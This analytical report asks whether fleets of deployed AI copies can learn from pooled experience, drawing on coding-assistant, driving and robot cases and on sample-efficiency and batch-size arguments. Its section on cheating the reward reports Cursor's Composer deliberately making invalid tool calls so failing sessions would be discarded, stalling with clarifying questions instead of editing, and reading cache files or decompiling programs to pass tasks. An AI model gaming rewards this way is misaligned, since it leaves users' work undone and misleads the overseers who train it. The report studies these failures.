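Most of those 107 trillion tokens a day are useless as training data. Much of the total is text that a model reads over and over. A copy knows only what is in its current input, so at every step of a session the software sends it everything that came before. If a session has *n* steps and each adds *s* tokens, the copy processes

*s* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *s* × *n* × (*n* + 1) / 2

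tokens in total, although the log contains only *s* × *n* tokens of new text. With 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, it processes 1,275,000 tokens to produce a log of 50,000, about 25 times as much. With nine steps, the ratio is 5. Providers often keep the results of earlier reading in a cache to save computation. If Google leaves cached text out of its count, this discount should be smaller.

Many requests are also nearly the same. Thousands of people ask for the same football result, and a shop may apply one instruction to a million product descriptions. Google's total presumably includes the AI summaries above its search results, which more than 2.5 billion people see each month. Some repetition helps a system that learns slowly, but at some point further copies become less useful.

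The developer also has to exclude sessions that don't show whether the AI succeeded, unless it can score them another way. When someone asks a chatbot about a tax rule and closes the window, the log doesn't show whether the answer was right or whether the person acted on it.

Finally, the developer may not use every session. In May, Google's API traffic was 19 billion tokens a minute, about a quarter of the company's total. Excluding only API customers' sessions would remove that quarter, and excluding users who opt out would remove more.

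No provider publishes the shares needed to calculate these discounts. The estimate in the table is therefore this report's own calculation, using assumed shares meant to be pessimistic in the low case and generous in the high one.

| Discount | Low case: share kept | Tokens left a day | High case: share kept | Tokens left a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting total | | 107 trillion | | 107 trillion |
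| Re-read and cached text | 1/25 | 4.3 trillion | 1/5 | 21 trillion |
| Near-identical requests | 1/10 | 430 billion | 1/2 | 11 trillion |
| No sign of success | 1/20 | 21 billion | 1/2 | 5.3 trillion |
| Sessions off limits | 1/10 | 2.1 billion | 1/2 | 2.7 trillion |
| **Childhoods a day** | | **about 11** | | **about 13,000** |

The two results differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which reflects how little outsiders know. Multiplying the shares also assumes that the discounts are independent, which isn't quite true. For example, long agent sessions lose the most to re-reading, but they are also the most likely to end in a test that passes or fails.

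Even on the low estimate, Google's fleet gathers more usable text in a day than a person takes in over a lifetime. Measured in the accountant's half-years, it gathers between 800 and a million a day. But this experience covers every kind of work. If the low estimate is spread evenly over 1,000 occupations, each gets less than one half-year a day, or about 290 a year, which a large accounting firm could match with a single intake of trainees.

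A model also learns less from a half-year of logs than an accountant would from the same experience. Patel thinks people are somewhere between thousands and millions of times more sample efficient than current models. Dividing the low estimate by a thousand, or the high estimate by a million, leaves about one human half-year of learning a day for all occupations together. The gap in sample efficiency may be much smaller when a trained model only has to learn a variation on something it already knows, though Patel argues that trained models still need far more data than people for each new skill. After these two corrections, the raw token count, though very large, doesn't settle the comparison in the fleet's favour.

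### A million days and one career

If a fleet gathers Steinhardt's 2,740 years of experience in a day, that experience is made up of a million separate days, which for some purposes is better than one long career. Suppose a bookkeeper has a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting a certain kind of invoice fraud on any given day. One person would meet it about once in 274 years, while a million copies would meet it ten times a day, at different firms and in different forms.

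A fleet does much worse at learning from consequences that are slow to appear. If the accountant books a deposit wrongly in March and the auditor objects the following January, the accountant can recall what she was thinking and change her habits. In the fleet, one copy books the deposit and a different one reads the auditor's letter ten months later, so neither knows both the reasoning and the result. Adding copies doesn't help. A million copies that each work for one day see a million decisions, but none of them sees a consequence of its own decision that takes longer than a day to appear.

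Steinhardt suggested that ChatGPT could observe more about human nature in an hour than a person does in a lifetime, since a million hour-long conversations add up to 114 years. If each conversation were a first hour with a stranger, the model would learn a lot about how people ask for help but little about how a business partnership breaks down over ten years.

Longer sessions help somewhat. The tasks of more than eight hours that Johnston and colleagues counted let an agent see by the afternoon whether its morning plan worked, although the eight hours are an estimate of how long a human would take, and the agent may finish sooner. Steinhardt's very rough guess was that the model of 2030 could work for several human days before it needed a reset or outside guidance, which is still far less than ten months.

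The developer can recover some of the lost connections by linking the March session to the January one. This requires an identifier common to both sessions, permission to keep the records that long, and a reliable way to trace the auditor's complaint to the entry that caused it. The developer also has to wait until January, however many copies it runs, but it would then have thousands of bookings with their outcomes, while the accountant has a handful. For work where the rules stay the same from year to year, the fleet's handicap is therefore mostly delay and record-keeping. In a business that changes every few months, the lesson may be worthless by the time the outcome is known.

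The accountant also builds each day on what she learned before, so 2,740 years would give her a million rounds of trying something, seeing how it went and adjusting. A million copies working on the same day all start from the same weights, and may all make the same beginner's mistake. Together they get one round, and the next begins only when the developer releases a new version. With weekly releases, a fleet would get 52 rounds a year. Some skills, such as recognising the many ways in which invoices go wrong, need very few rounds, while others, such as negotiating with one supplier over several years, depend almost entirely on repeated rounds.

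A reader of Steinhardt's forecast thought the comparison with human years could be misleading. People who study something actively look for gaps in what they know, connect things they learned separately, and decide when to try something new and when to rely on what works. Somebody who did this for 2,500 years could go very deep into one subject after another. The reader argued that a language model that learns from feedback on its answers does none of this, because it only responds to the questions it gets. Users also tend to ask it questions they expect it to handle well, so it gets the least feedback where it is weakest. The reader agreed that a fleet would acquire a lot of knowledge, but considered that knowledge too different in kind to measure in human years.

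The strongest part of this criticism is that users choose the questions, because this applies to any fleet that learns from ordinary use, and more users of the same sort won't fix it. If nobody trusts the model with a year-end closing, the logs won't contain one. The point about exploration is easier to answer, since a developer can deliberately send copies to look for gaps, as in the AdaRSI experiments with robots. But the developer has to pay for this practice and build a realistic setting for it, whereas customers bring their own problems and often pay for the computation.

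## What happened where fleet learning has been tried?

The clearest commercial results come from coding assistants, whose users bring real problems all day and show within minutes whether they liked the answer. Self-driving cars are an older example and needed far more data. Recent robot experiments have retrained one model on experience gathered across many tasks, which is close to fleet learning, but the robots were not a fleet deployed to do real work.

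### Cursor's autocomplete

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept. The model runs on every user action, over 400 million times a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). Each acceptance or rejection gives Cursor a free score.

Jain explains the reward with a simplified version. Suppose a suggestion is worth showing only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

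0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A model trained on this reward learns to show nothing when its guess is probably wrong. Cursor's real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of whether it leads on to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The update rule in this kind of RL assumes that the version being trained made the suggestions, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and watch how users react to it. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

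The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so users got roughly the same amount of help with fewer interruptions. This improvement seems to come more from learning when not to make a suggestion than from learning to write better code.

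### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson and colleagues described the cycle in March 2026. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of the model, collecting billions of tokens of interactions per cycle. The company converts the responses into rewards and uses them to update all the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing important has got worse. If the results are good, the company releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

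Coding models usually practise in simulated environments, where experiments are cheaper and safer. Jackson and colleagues turned to live use because a simulation can reproduce the computer well but not the person giving the instructions. Other researchers train models to play the user, but these models make errors, and the agent then learns to please a simulated user instead of a real one.

Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one:

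| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (the wait for a response) | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, and it gave no starting levels, numbers of users or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 80 of every 100 edits had survived before, almost 82 survived afterwards. If 10 of every 100 users had sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, 9.7 did afterwards. Such gains are probably worthwhile across a large customer base, but they are small changes in behaviour, and the largest is in speed. None shows that Composer learned a new skill. Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles the gains took, so we can't calculate how much the model learned per round or per billion tokens.

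### Two ways to cheat the reward

Training on users' reactions twice taught Composer to raise its score without doing better work, which is known as reward hacking. In the first case, Cursor had been discarding sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, meaning a wrongly formed request to read a file or run a command. Suppose Composer has a one in five chance of succeeding at a hard task, and scores 1 for success and −1 for failure. An honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a discarded session scores 0. Composer therefore learned to make invalid tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those sessions and counting the invalid calls as failures.

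The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer learned to put off risky edits, which could lower its reward, by asking the user to clarify the request, which could not. Cursor wanted Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

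Tab and Composer needed different rewards for doing nothing, even though the users and the company were the same. For Tab, a reward of zero for silence was the right design, since a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. A Composer user has asked for a piece of work, so the same reward would have been a loophole that let the model leave the work undone.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their code to work, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. This is partly right, since a customer who keeps getting questions instead of code will eventually complain or leave. But the complaint helps only if it enters the reward, or if somebody is watching a second measure, as Cursor was with the editing rate. A bookkeeping fleet would need similar checks. If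 its reward came from entries that users left unchanged, the model might learn to ask about every difficult invoice and book only the easy ones.

### What Cursor did next

Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, makes it harder to tell how much live use contributes. Cursor released it on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company credits the model's improvement to larger-scale training, harder practice environments and new training methods, and gives no new results from real-time RL. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it and pass the original tests.

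One of the new methods corrects single steps in long sessions. Cursor finds a step that went wrong and inserts a short hint there, such as a list of available tools. It then uses distillation to train the model, at that step only, to respond without the hint as it does with it. The method could be useful to any fleet with long sessions, if a person or program can find the bad step and write the hint.

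Composer also reward hacked on synthetic tasks, so live feedback is not the only source of the problem. In one task, it found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the code it was supposed to rewrite. In another, it decompiled a finished program to reconstruct the missing piece.

Customers' sessions have also been pooled on a scale far beyond one five-hour cycle. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which had acquired Cursor, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how users and agents work with code. The model is meant for finance and legal work as well as software. But the company also trained it on many other things and published no comparison with a version that lacked the user data, so nobody outside can say what that data added.

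The data for the same training run accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own code, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench. Cursor couldn't tell how large the advantage was, and left the benchmark out of its published comparison. Any developer that pools its records this widely risks training on the answers to its own tests, which are meant to stop a bad checkpoint from reaching every customer.

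### Other coding assistants

Tencent reported a much larger gain than Cursor did. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company retrained the code-completion model in its CodeBuddy product on the code that programmers finally wrote. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

Their method uses corrections instead of scores. When the completion model receives a request, the software records the code before and after the cursor. It tracks the text between these two pieces as long as both stay in place and the programmer keeps working there. Once the programmer moves elsewhere, the software treats the text now between them as the right answer. A larger model trims this text to the length of a sensible suggestion, and another check removes faulty code, passwords and personal data. The completion model then learns to produce the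 trimmed text.

The main training set was surprisingly small. CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each generated an average of 273 requests a day, or about 2.7 million in total. The training set contained 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests. Choosing the examples took most of the effort. The right response is often to suggest nothing, but when the training set had too many examples of this, the model made too few suggestions. For a training set of this size, one such example for every ten others worked best.

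The size of the training set was also fixed. The monthly improvements came from better ways of extracting, trimming, checking and mixing the records, so they mostly reflect Tencent's engineers learning to use experience rather than the model's copies gathering more of it. Dong and colleagues separately tested larger training sets for the Python programming language. Scores kept improving, with some exceptions, as the sets grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, but the scores came from comparing the model's output with reference text, not from observing users.

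Although acceptance rose by ten points, the share of users' code that the model wrote rose by only 3.1 points, from 35.2% to 38.3%. GitHub's *The road to better completions* suggests one reason the two measures can differ. GitHub had tuned the original version of Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, and then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters users keep, and reported a 20% improvement on that measure with a later model. Dong and colleagues add that the code a programmer leaves in place may be a quick workaround, which a model trained on that code will learn.

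GitHub has also used pooled experience to train its Copilot models. It began with the interactions of employees at Microsoft, its parent company, and says that acceptance rates for Copilot's suggestions then increased in several programming languages. It later asked its users for the same kind of data, including the suggestions they accepted or changed and the code around their cursor.

Google ran the most convincing test, though with a different kind of experience, its internal engineering records. In *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) continued training a Gemini model on about a trillion tokens of these records. In a blind A/B test with 29,000 Google developers, the customised model needed 23% fewer iterations per turn than ordinary Gemini, and about 17% more of its code survived.

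Google took some of the training examples from its records without anyone labelling them. Its code editor saves snapshots as a developer works. If the program fails to build at the second snapshot but builds at the fifth, the error message is the problem and the edits in between are the repair. Google extracted millions of examples this way. Others came from code reviews, each consisting of the original code, a reviewer's comment and the edit that resolved it.

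Kini and colleagues trained their model only on records of human engineers' work, not on agents' own records. Their result is evidence that a strong general model can learn a lot from an organisation's accumulated work, but it is weaker evidence about whether copies generate equally good lessons. They also didn't compare the customised model with ordinary Gemini given a search tool for the same documents, which would have been a cheaper way to supply some of the knowledge.

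### Driving

A car can record training data even when a human is driving. Tesla can draw on its customers' cars, while Waymo operates its own robotaxis. Since most driving is uneventful, developers have to select unusual moments, such as a sudden stop or a driver taking over from the software. A takeover marks a likely mistake by the software and shows what a person did instead. Many labels also come from the recording itself. If a cyclist swerves, the later frames show where she went, and the developer can train the model to predict this from the earlier ones.

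Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training data as a teenager learning to drive, Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. His estimate counts the teenager's 16 years of experience of the physical world as training data, in addition to about 20 hours of driving practice.

Patel doesn't show how he arrived at this ratio. At 16 waking hours a day, 16 years come to about 93,000 hours, so the ratio implies between 93 million and 930 million hours of driving. A million customers' cars, each driven for an hour a day, would collect that in between three months and two and a half years. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis working 16 hours a day would need between 5 and 53 years. For a robotaxi company of that size, the ratio is plausible only if it includes simulated driving or measures the volume of data rather than hours, since a car with many cameras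 and other sensors records more in an hour than a person sees.

The comparison also overstates the teenager's advantage, because 20 hours of practice produce only a beginner, and beginners crash much more often than experienced drivers. Waymo's driverless cars carry paying passengers, which a person with 20 hours of practice would not be allowed to do. But even experienced drivers have driven for only a few thousand hours, so using them for the comparison closes only a small part of the gap.

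The data produced a driver that the company can copy. Each new human driver needs another 20 hours of deliberate practice, whereas a new robotaxi needs none. Counting only this practice, since children get their experience of the physical world anyway, 93 million hours equal the practice of nearly 5 million learners, and 930 million hours equal that of about 47 million. By the amortisation argument, pooling would save practice overall only if the software replaced more learners than that. A large country has enough drivers to pass this high threshold, and a car that works 16 hours a day can replace several people who each drive one hour a day.

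We can't tell from mileage how much of the progress came from pooling, because driving companies improved their sensors, computers and training methods while the data grew. An A/B test would separate these causes, but mileage totals don't. Testing is also much slower for driving than for code. Cursor can release a version after five hours because a bad edit is easy to undo. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and to be 95% confident that a system's rate is below one per 100 million, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 3,000 robotaxis would take around ten months to drive that far. By then the company would probably have retrained the model, so the record would apply to an earlier version.

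### Robots

Robots need pooled experience more than most systems do. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while robot models still can't manage complex, open-ended tasks after training on millions of hours of demonstrations. But few robots work outside controlled settings, so robot developers usually have to create the experience that software companies get from their customers.

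In the AdaRSI experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a specialist model on pooled demonstrations and tested it in kitchens and with objects that were new to the robot's original model. The specialist's average gain on the 16 unfamiliar tasks came entirely from sorting bottles for recycling, which went from 0% to 54%. Gains and losses on the other 15 tasks cancelled out exactly.

In a second, broader set of tests, the robot's model knew the basic tasks, but Wang and colleagues had changed the conditions, for instance by moving the cameras or delaying the robot's actions. Better procedures raised the success rate from 32.9% to 39.1%, and adding the specialist raised it to 49.1%. The second gain came entirely from the 21 of 47 test cases in which the system used the specialist, where success rose from 29.3% to 51.7%. Success in the other 26 stayed at 47.1%. Keeping the original model for movements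 that already worked protected those 26 cases, but it also meant that the lessons were stored in a second model alongside the original.

In simulation, only 755 of 4,457 attempts (17%) to collect a demonstration produced a usable one, even though the agent could consult information that a deployed robot wouldn't have. Wang and colleagues also had one real humanoid robot, rather than a fleet, collect its own demonstrations of picking up fallen bottles, and it completed more tasks after training on them.

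In *ESI*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to learning on the job. A language model acts as supervisor and chooses the next step, such as grasping the red block with the left arm. A separate action model proposes the movement, and the supervisor accepts or corrects it. After each round of practice, the system retrains the action model on the movements that worked, including the supervisor's corrections and useful steps from attempts that failed overall. It also revises the supervisor's written instructions and list of skills, but leaves the supervisor's weights fixed. The improved system then gathers the experience for the next round.

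On ten selected tasks from a benchmark called RoboDojo, the system succeeded 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for a competing system that also combined two kinds of model. It packed objects into a box in 10 of 20 attempts. The published success rates for a language model and an action model working alone were 0% and 2.7%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pooling, because joining two models with different strengths would probably have helped even without retraining. The practice also took place on benchmark tasks, where the developers could see whether each step had worked, while a robot in somebody's kitchen may get very little feedback.

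### What the successful cases share

The best evidence from real use comes from the coding assistants. All of them do a narrow kind of work many times, get quick feedback on whether they did it well, and belong to companies with access to the records.

| Product | Repeated task | What supplies the feedback | Whose work it learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Suggest the next edit | Acceptance or rejection, at once | Users |
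| Composer | Edit code on request | Users' reactions, within an hour | Users |
| CodeBuddy | Complete code at the cursor | The code left in place, after minutes or hours | Programmers at Tencent Cloud |
| Copilot | Complete code and predict edits | Suggestions accepted or changed | Microsoft employees, then users who took part |
| Gemini for Google | Write and repair Google's code | Successful builds, reviews and later edits | Google's own engineers |

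When many copies repeat the same task, they produce enough examples for a slow learner, and the developer can keep only the good ones. Tencent could discard almost everything it recorded and still have 50,000 good examples. A developer whose copies each did something different could not be that selective.

Quick feedback lets the developer connect a result to the action that caused it, and correct a bad reward before the model has exploited it for long. Jackson and colleagues expect this to become harder as agents work for hours without supervision. The agents will get fewer reactions from users, though each should be more informative because the user is judging a finished piece of work.

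Access to the data is the least technical condition and perhaps the most restrictive. Tencent, Google and GitHub all used records from within their own corporate groups, where permission is easiest to arrange and the programmers share tools and habits. Cursor shows that customers' records can work too, but Cursor controls the editor its customers use, so it can see what happens to an edit after the agent makes it.

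Bookkeeping would only partly meet these conditions. There are thousands of similar invoices, and a bookkeeper may correct a wrong entry the same afternoon, so a fleet could probably learn to process invoices much as CodeBuddy learned to complete code. But a deposit booked to the wrong account may go unnoticed until the audit. The records also belong to a thousand different firms, some of them competitors, and each would have to agree to share them.

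## How much does each additional copy add?

In 2023, Ferenc Huszár objected that Hinton's argument deals mostly with how quickly copies can share what they learn, and little with how much each of them learns. If an interaction teaches a model far less than it would teach a person, running many copies in parallel may not help much. In his example, someone who is told that verbs come last in an unfamiliar language can apply the rule in her next sentence, while a model that learns only through small changes to its weights has to see the pattern in a great many sentences. A fleet therefore needs many copies just to make up for how slowly each one learns.

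In-context learning has since addressed much of this. When the rule is in its input, a current model will usually apply it straight away. Patel points out that GPT-3 was already so good at this that its developers put the ability in the title of their paper, though he thinks there is plenty of progress to make in comprehension and in how much input a model can handle. But the model loses what it learned when the session ends. Leaving aside notes and stored memory, the developer can keep the lesson only by training on the sessions, which is the slow kind of learning Huszár had in mind.

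### How long a lesson takes

We can put numbers on the objection. Suppose each copy meets a certain event at a rate of *p* times a day, *N* copies can meet it, and training needs *k* examples. The fleet then meets the event *Np* times a day, and the lesson takes

*k* / (*Np*) days.

Suppose each copy meets a particular invoicing error once in 10,000 days, and the model needs 1,000 examples to learn how to handle it. A million copies meet the error 100 times a day, so they collect enough examples in 10 days. If the error occurs only at one site, where five copies work, collecting 1,000 examples takes two million days, or almost 5,500 years. *N* is therefore the number of copies that could meet the event, which may be far smaller than the fleet.

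A person who needs *h* examples waits *h*/*p* days for them, so the fleet is faster when *N* is larger than *k*/*h*, however rare the event. The amortisation argument gave the same threshold for the total number of examples. The ratio *k*/*h* is the gap in sample efficiency, which Patel puts somewhere between thousands and millions. If the gap is 1,000, a million copies that all meet the same kind of event learn from it 1,000 times as fast as one person. If the gap is a million, they only keep pace with her. Huszár's objection therefore doesn't rule out fleet learning, but it does set a minimum size for the fleet. (This is a comparison of speed, and says nothing about cost.)

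The formula is optimistic in two ways. It counts every encounter, although many leave no record the developer can use. If only one in a hundred leaves a usable record, the 10 days become 1,000. The formula also assumes that 100 examples collected on the same day teach the model as much as 100 collected one after another, which stops being true for a large enough fleet.

### How little information a pass or fail carries

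The number of examples a model needs depends partly on how much information each one contains. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the amount of information per example in bits in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in existing text. Each token shows the model which of perhaps 100,000 possibilities was right. This provides at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can guess most of the text. In RL on pass-or-fail tasks, the model gets at most one bit for the whole attempt. Ord estimated that an attempt at a hard reasoning problem took more than 10,000 tokens, and that one at a long software task probably took more than a million. On the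 longest tasks, RL therefore provides roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same amount of computation.

Even one bit is a best case. If the model passes a fraction *q* of its attempts, the average information per attempt is

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

A pass/fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information on average when the model passes half the time, 0.29 bits when it passes 95% of the time and 0.08 bits when it passes 99% of the time. A commercial fleet is likely to be near the low end, because customers mostly give it work that it does well. If a million copies each finish one task a day and pass 95% of the time, a day's verdicts contain at most about 290,000 bits. At 3 bits per token, pre-training gets that much from fewer than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one novel.

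Ord himself pointed out that this is less damning than it looks. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less than the limit in pre-training too. The information also differs in value. Whether a task succeeded nearly always matters for that task, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters.

Developers can also give partial credit, although Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a single score at the end of an attempt with rewards that included at least three checkable signals along the way. Each attempt with the richer rewards was worth between 1.4 and 2.1 attempts with a single score, which is a useful gain but far smaller than a factor of a million.

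A fleet can do better by training on users' corrections, as Tencent did with CodeBuddy. A correction gives the right answer token by token, much as pre-training does. Ord's limit applies most strongly to agents that work alone for a long time and get one verdict at the end. He quotes Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, who pointed out that a model trained to run month-long projects would learn very slowly if it got only one bit from each. With a million copies, the developer would get up to a million bits a month, but would still wait a month for the first one.

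### When new situations run out

Each additional copy also tends to learn less that is new. Patel expects the first 1,000 copies working as consultants to learn a great deal each, and the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubts that consulting has enough rare situations for the millionth copy to see something important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggests that the gains may follow a power law in the number of copies, meaning that each tenfold increase in the fleet brings the same proportional improvement. One reader replied that this might be true of consulting, but that many jobs have a great many rare situations. The reader thought that in AI research or physical work, even the billionth copy would come across important things that no other copy had seen.

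The disagreement comes down to how quickly situations become rare. Suppose we rank the situations in a job from the commonest to the rarest, and the *i*-th makes up a share *C*/*i*ˢ of all encounters, where *s* is greater than 1 and *C* is a constant. After *n* encounters, the fleet has probably met the *i*-th situation if *n* × *C*/*i*ˢ is at least 1, or in other words if

*i* ≤ (*Cn*)^(1/*s*).

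The number of distinct situations a fleet meets therefore grows as *n*^(1/*s*). For *s* = 2, a fleet 1,000 times as large meets about 32 times as many. The second thousand copies add 41% as many new situations as the first thousand, which fits Patel's description. The last thousand in a fleet of a million add less than 2% as many as the first thousand.

The same formula gives the chance that the next encounter will be with something new, which falls as *n*^(1/*s* − 1). The table shows what happens to both quantities when a large fleet becomes 1,000 times larger:

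| *s* | Distinct situations met | Chance that the next encounter is new |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (very long tail) | 534 times as many | Falls by a factor of 1.9 |
| 1.5 | 100 times as many | Falls by a factor of 10 |
| 2 | 32 times as many | Falls by a factor of 32 |
| 3 (short tail) | 10 times as many | Falls by a factor of 100 |

With a long tail (*s* = 1.1), extra copies keep finding new situations, but each is so rare that learning them all barely halves the chance that a customer's next request will be unfamiliar. Customers may hardly notice the difference unless the rare situations are unusually serious, like a fraud or a road accident. With *s* = 3, extra copies find little, but the fleet has soon seen nearly everything that comes up. A developer could find out which case applies to bookkeeping by tracking how often new kinds of problems appear in its logs.

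So far, we have assumed that one encounter with a situation is enough to learn it. If the model needs *k* examples of each situation, we replace *n* with *n*/*k*. A million copies that need 1,000 examples of each situation therefore cover only as many situations as 1,000 copies that need one. With *s* = 2, that is still about 32 times as many as one person would cover if she learned from single examples and met as many situations a day as each copy.

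Diminishing returns also affect competition between developers. If *s* is 2, a company with ten times as many users as its rival meets only about three times as many situations. Patel observes that earlier supposed flywheels, such as data from chatbot users, have done very little to reduce competition between the leading companies. This is only weak evidence of diminishing returns because, as Patel notes, a lead may also disappear when rivals hire away staff or work out how a product was made.

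### Why bigger batches stop helping

Even if every copy brings back something useful, the developer may not be able to use all of it at once. Each training step updates the weights using the average gradient from a batch of examples. Each example's gradient is a noisy estimate of the direction that would help most. Doubling a small batch removes a lot of noise and lets the developer take a step almost twice as large, but once the batch is large enough that the average is close to the right direction, doubling it again hardly changes the average.

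McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the progress made in one update with a batch of size *B*:

progress = maximum progress / (1 + *B*_crit/*B*).

Here *B*_crit is the critical batch size, at which the noise is about as large as the signal. A batch a tenth of that size gets 9% of the maximum progress, a batch of exactly that size gets 50%, and one ten times larger gets 91%. Making the batch another hundred times larger adds only nine percentage points.

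For a whole training run, their model gives

(*S*/*S*_min − 1) × (*E*/*E*_min − 1) = 1,

where *S* is the number of updates and *E* the number of examples needed to reach a given level of skill, and *S*_min and *E*_min are the smallest possible values of each. At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. More copies can push the number of updates down towards *S*_min but never below it. If a skill took at least 50 updates and the developer needed a new release for each, weekly releases would take almost a year, whatever the size of the fleet.

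McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from about 20 images, for a small network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for five-a-side matches of the video game Dota 2. They suspected that the variety of situations in Dota made the gradients differ more from one another. The critical size also typically grew tenfold or more during training. As a model improves, the gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so it takes more examples to find the right direction. Large fleets should therefore be most useful for varied work that the model already does fairly well, which is a fair description of most commercial deployment.

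Later measurements on language models support part of this picture. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with between 85 million and 1.2 billion weights and found that the critical size grew with the amount of training data but hardly at all with the size of the model. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, continued training from saved checkpoints of two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, using batches of different sizes. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. They also found that the shortcut proposed by McCandlish and colleagues, which estimates the critical size from the noise in the gradients, gave values several orders of magnitude too low, so a developer would have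 to measure the limit for its own fleet.

A limit of 17 million tokens per update does not seriously restrict ordinary text prediction, because the developer could train on one batch after another. Even the pessimistic estimate of Google's usable text, 2.1 trillion tokens a day, would fill about 125,000 such batches. The developer could also train on corrections in sequence, since a corrected invoice stays correct after the weights change.

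RL is more restrictive. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 30 billion weights on maths problems. With batches of up to 8,192 answers, the model learned about as much from each answer at any batch size, as long as they raised the learning rate for larger batches. With batches of 16,384 or 32,768, it needed 1.6 times as many answers to reach the same accuracy. When they doubled a much smaller batch without changing the learning rate, it needed 67% more answers. *Two Clocks* (2026) reports that a large batch needed 20–45% more samples than a small one in another set of RL experiments.

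A developer can't divide a day's RL sessions into hundreds of successive batches, because this kind of RL requires sessions from the version being trained, as with Cursor's Tab. Suppose Cursor's Composer, with its five-hour cycle, had the same limit of 8,192 sessions per update and made one update per cycle. About 39,000 sessions a day would be enough, and a million copies with one session each a day would produce about 25 times as many. Composer's real limit is probably higher, because programmers' requests are more varied than maths problems and their reactions are a noisier signal than checking an answer.

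The surplus still has some value, especially for learning from rare events. An event that occurs in one session in 10,000 appears less than once, on average, in a batch of 8,192, and when it does appear, it has little effect on the weights because the other sessions far outnumber it. With a large fleet, the developer can search millions of sessions for such cases and put them together in one batch. Tencent used its fleet in much this way, training on less than 2% of one day's requests. Beyond a certain fleet size, additional copies help more by giving the developer a wider choice of sessions than by increasing the volume of training data.

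### More copies or more workplaces?

An additional copy can go to a new customer or join other copies at an existing one. He and colleagues' experiments suggest that this makes a large difference. They trained models with between 4 billion and 14 billion weights as agents that solved maths problems with a programming tool, repaired code and used websites and apps. They varied one kind of data at a time and measured how the error fell. They defined the error as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and it followed

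error = floor + constant × *D*^(−*α*),

where *D* is the amount of that kind of data. A larger exponent *α* means that more data of that kind helps more. The last column of the table gives the share of the error above the floor that disappears when *D* doubles.

| What doubles | Exponent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate worlds, such as code repositories, apps or websites | 0.44 | 26% |
| Different tools and rules within a world | 0.28 | 18% |
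| Clearly different tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Repeated attempts at the same task | 0.11 | 7% |
| New content in the same world, such as another fault in the same code | 0.07 | 5% |

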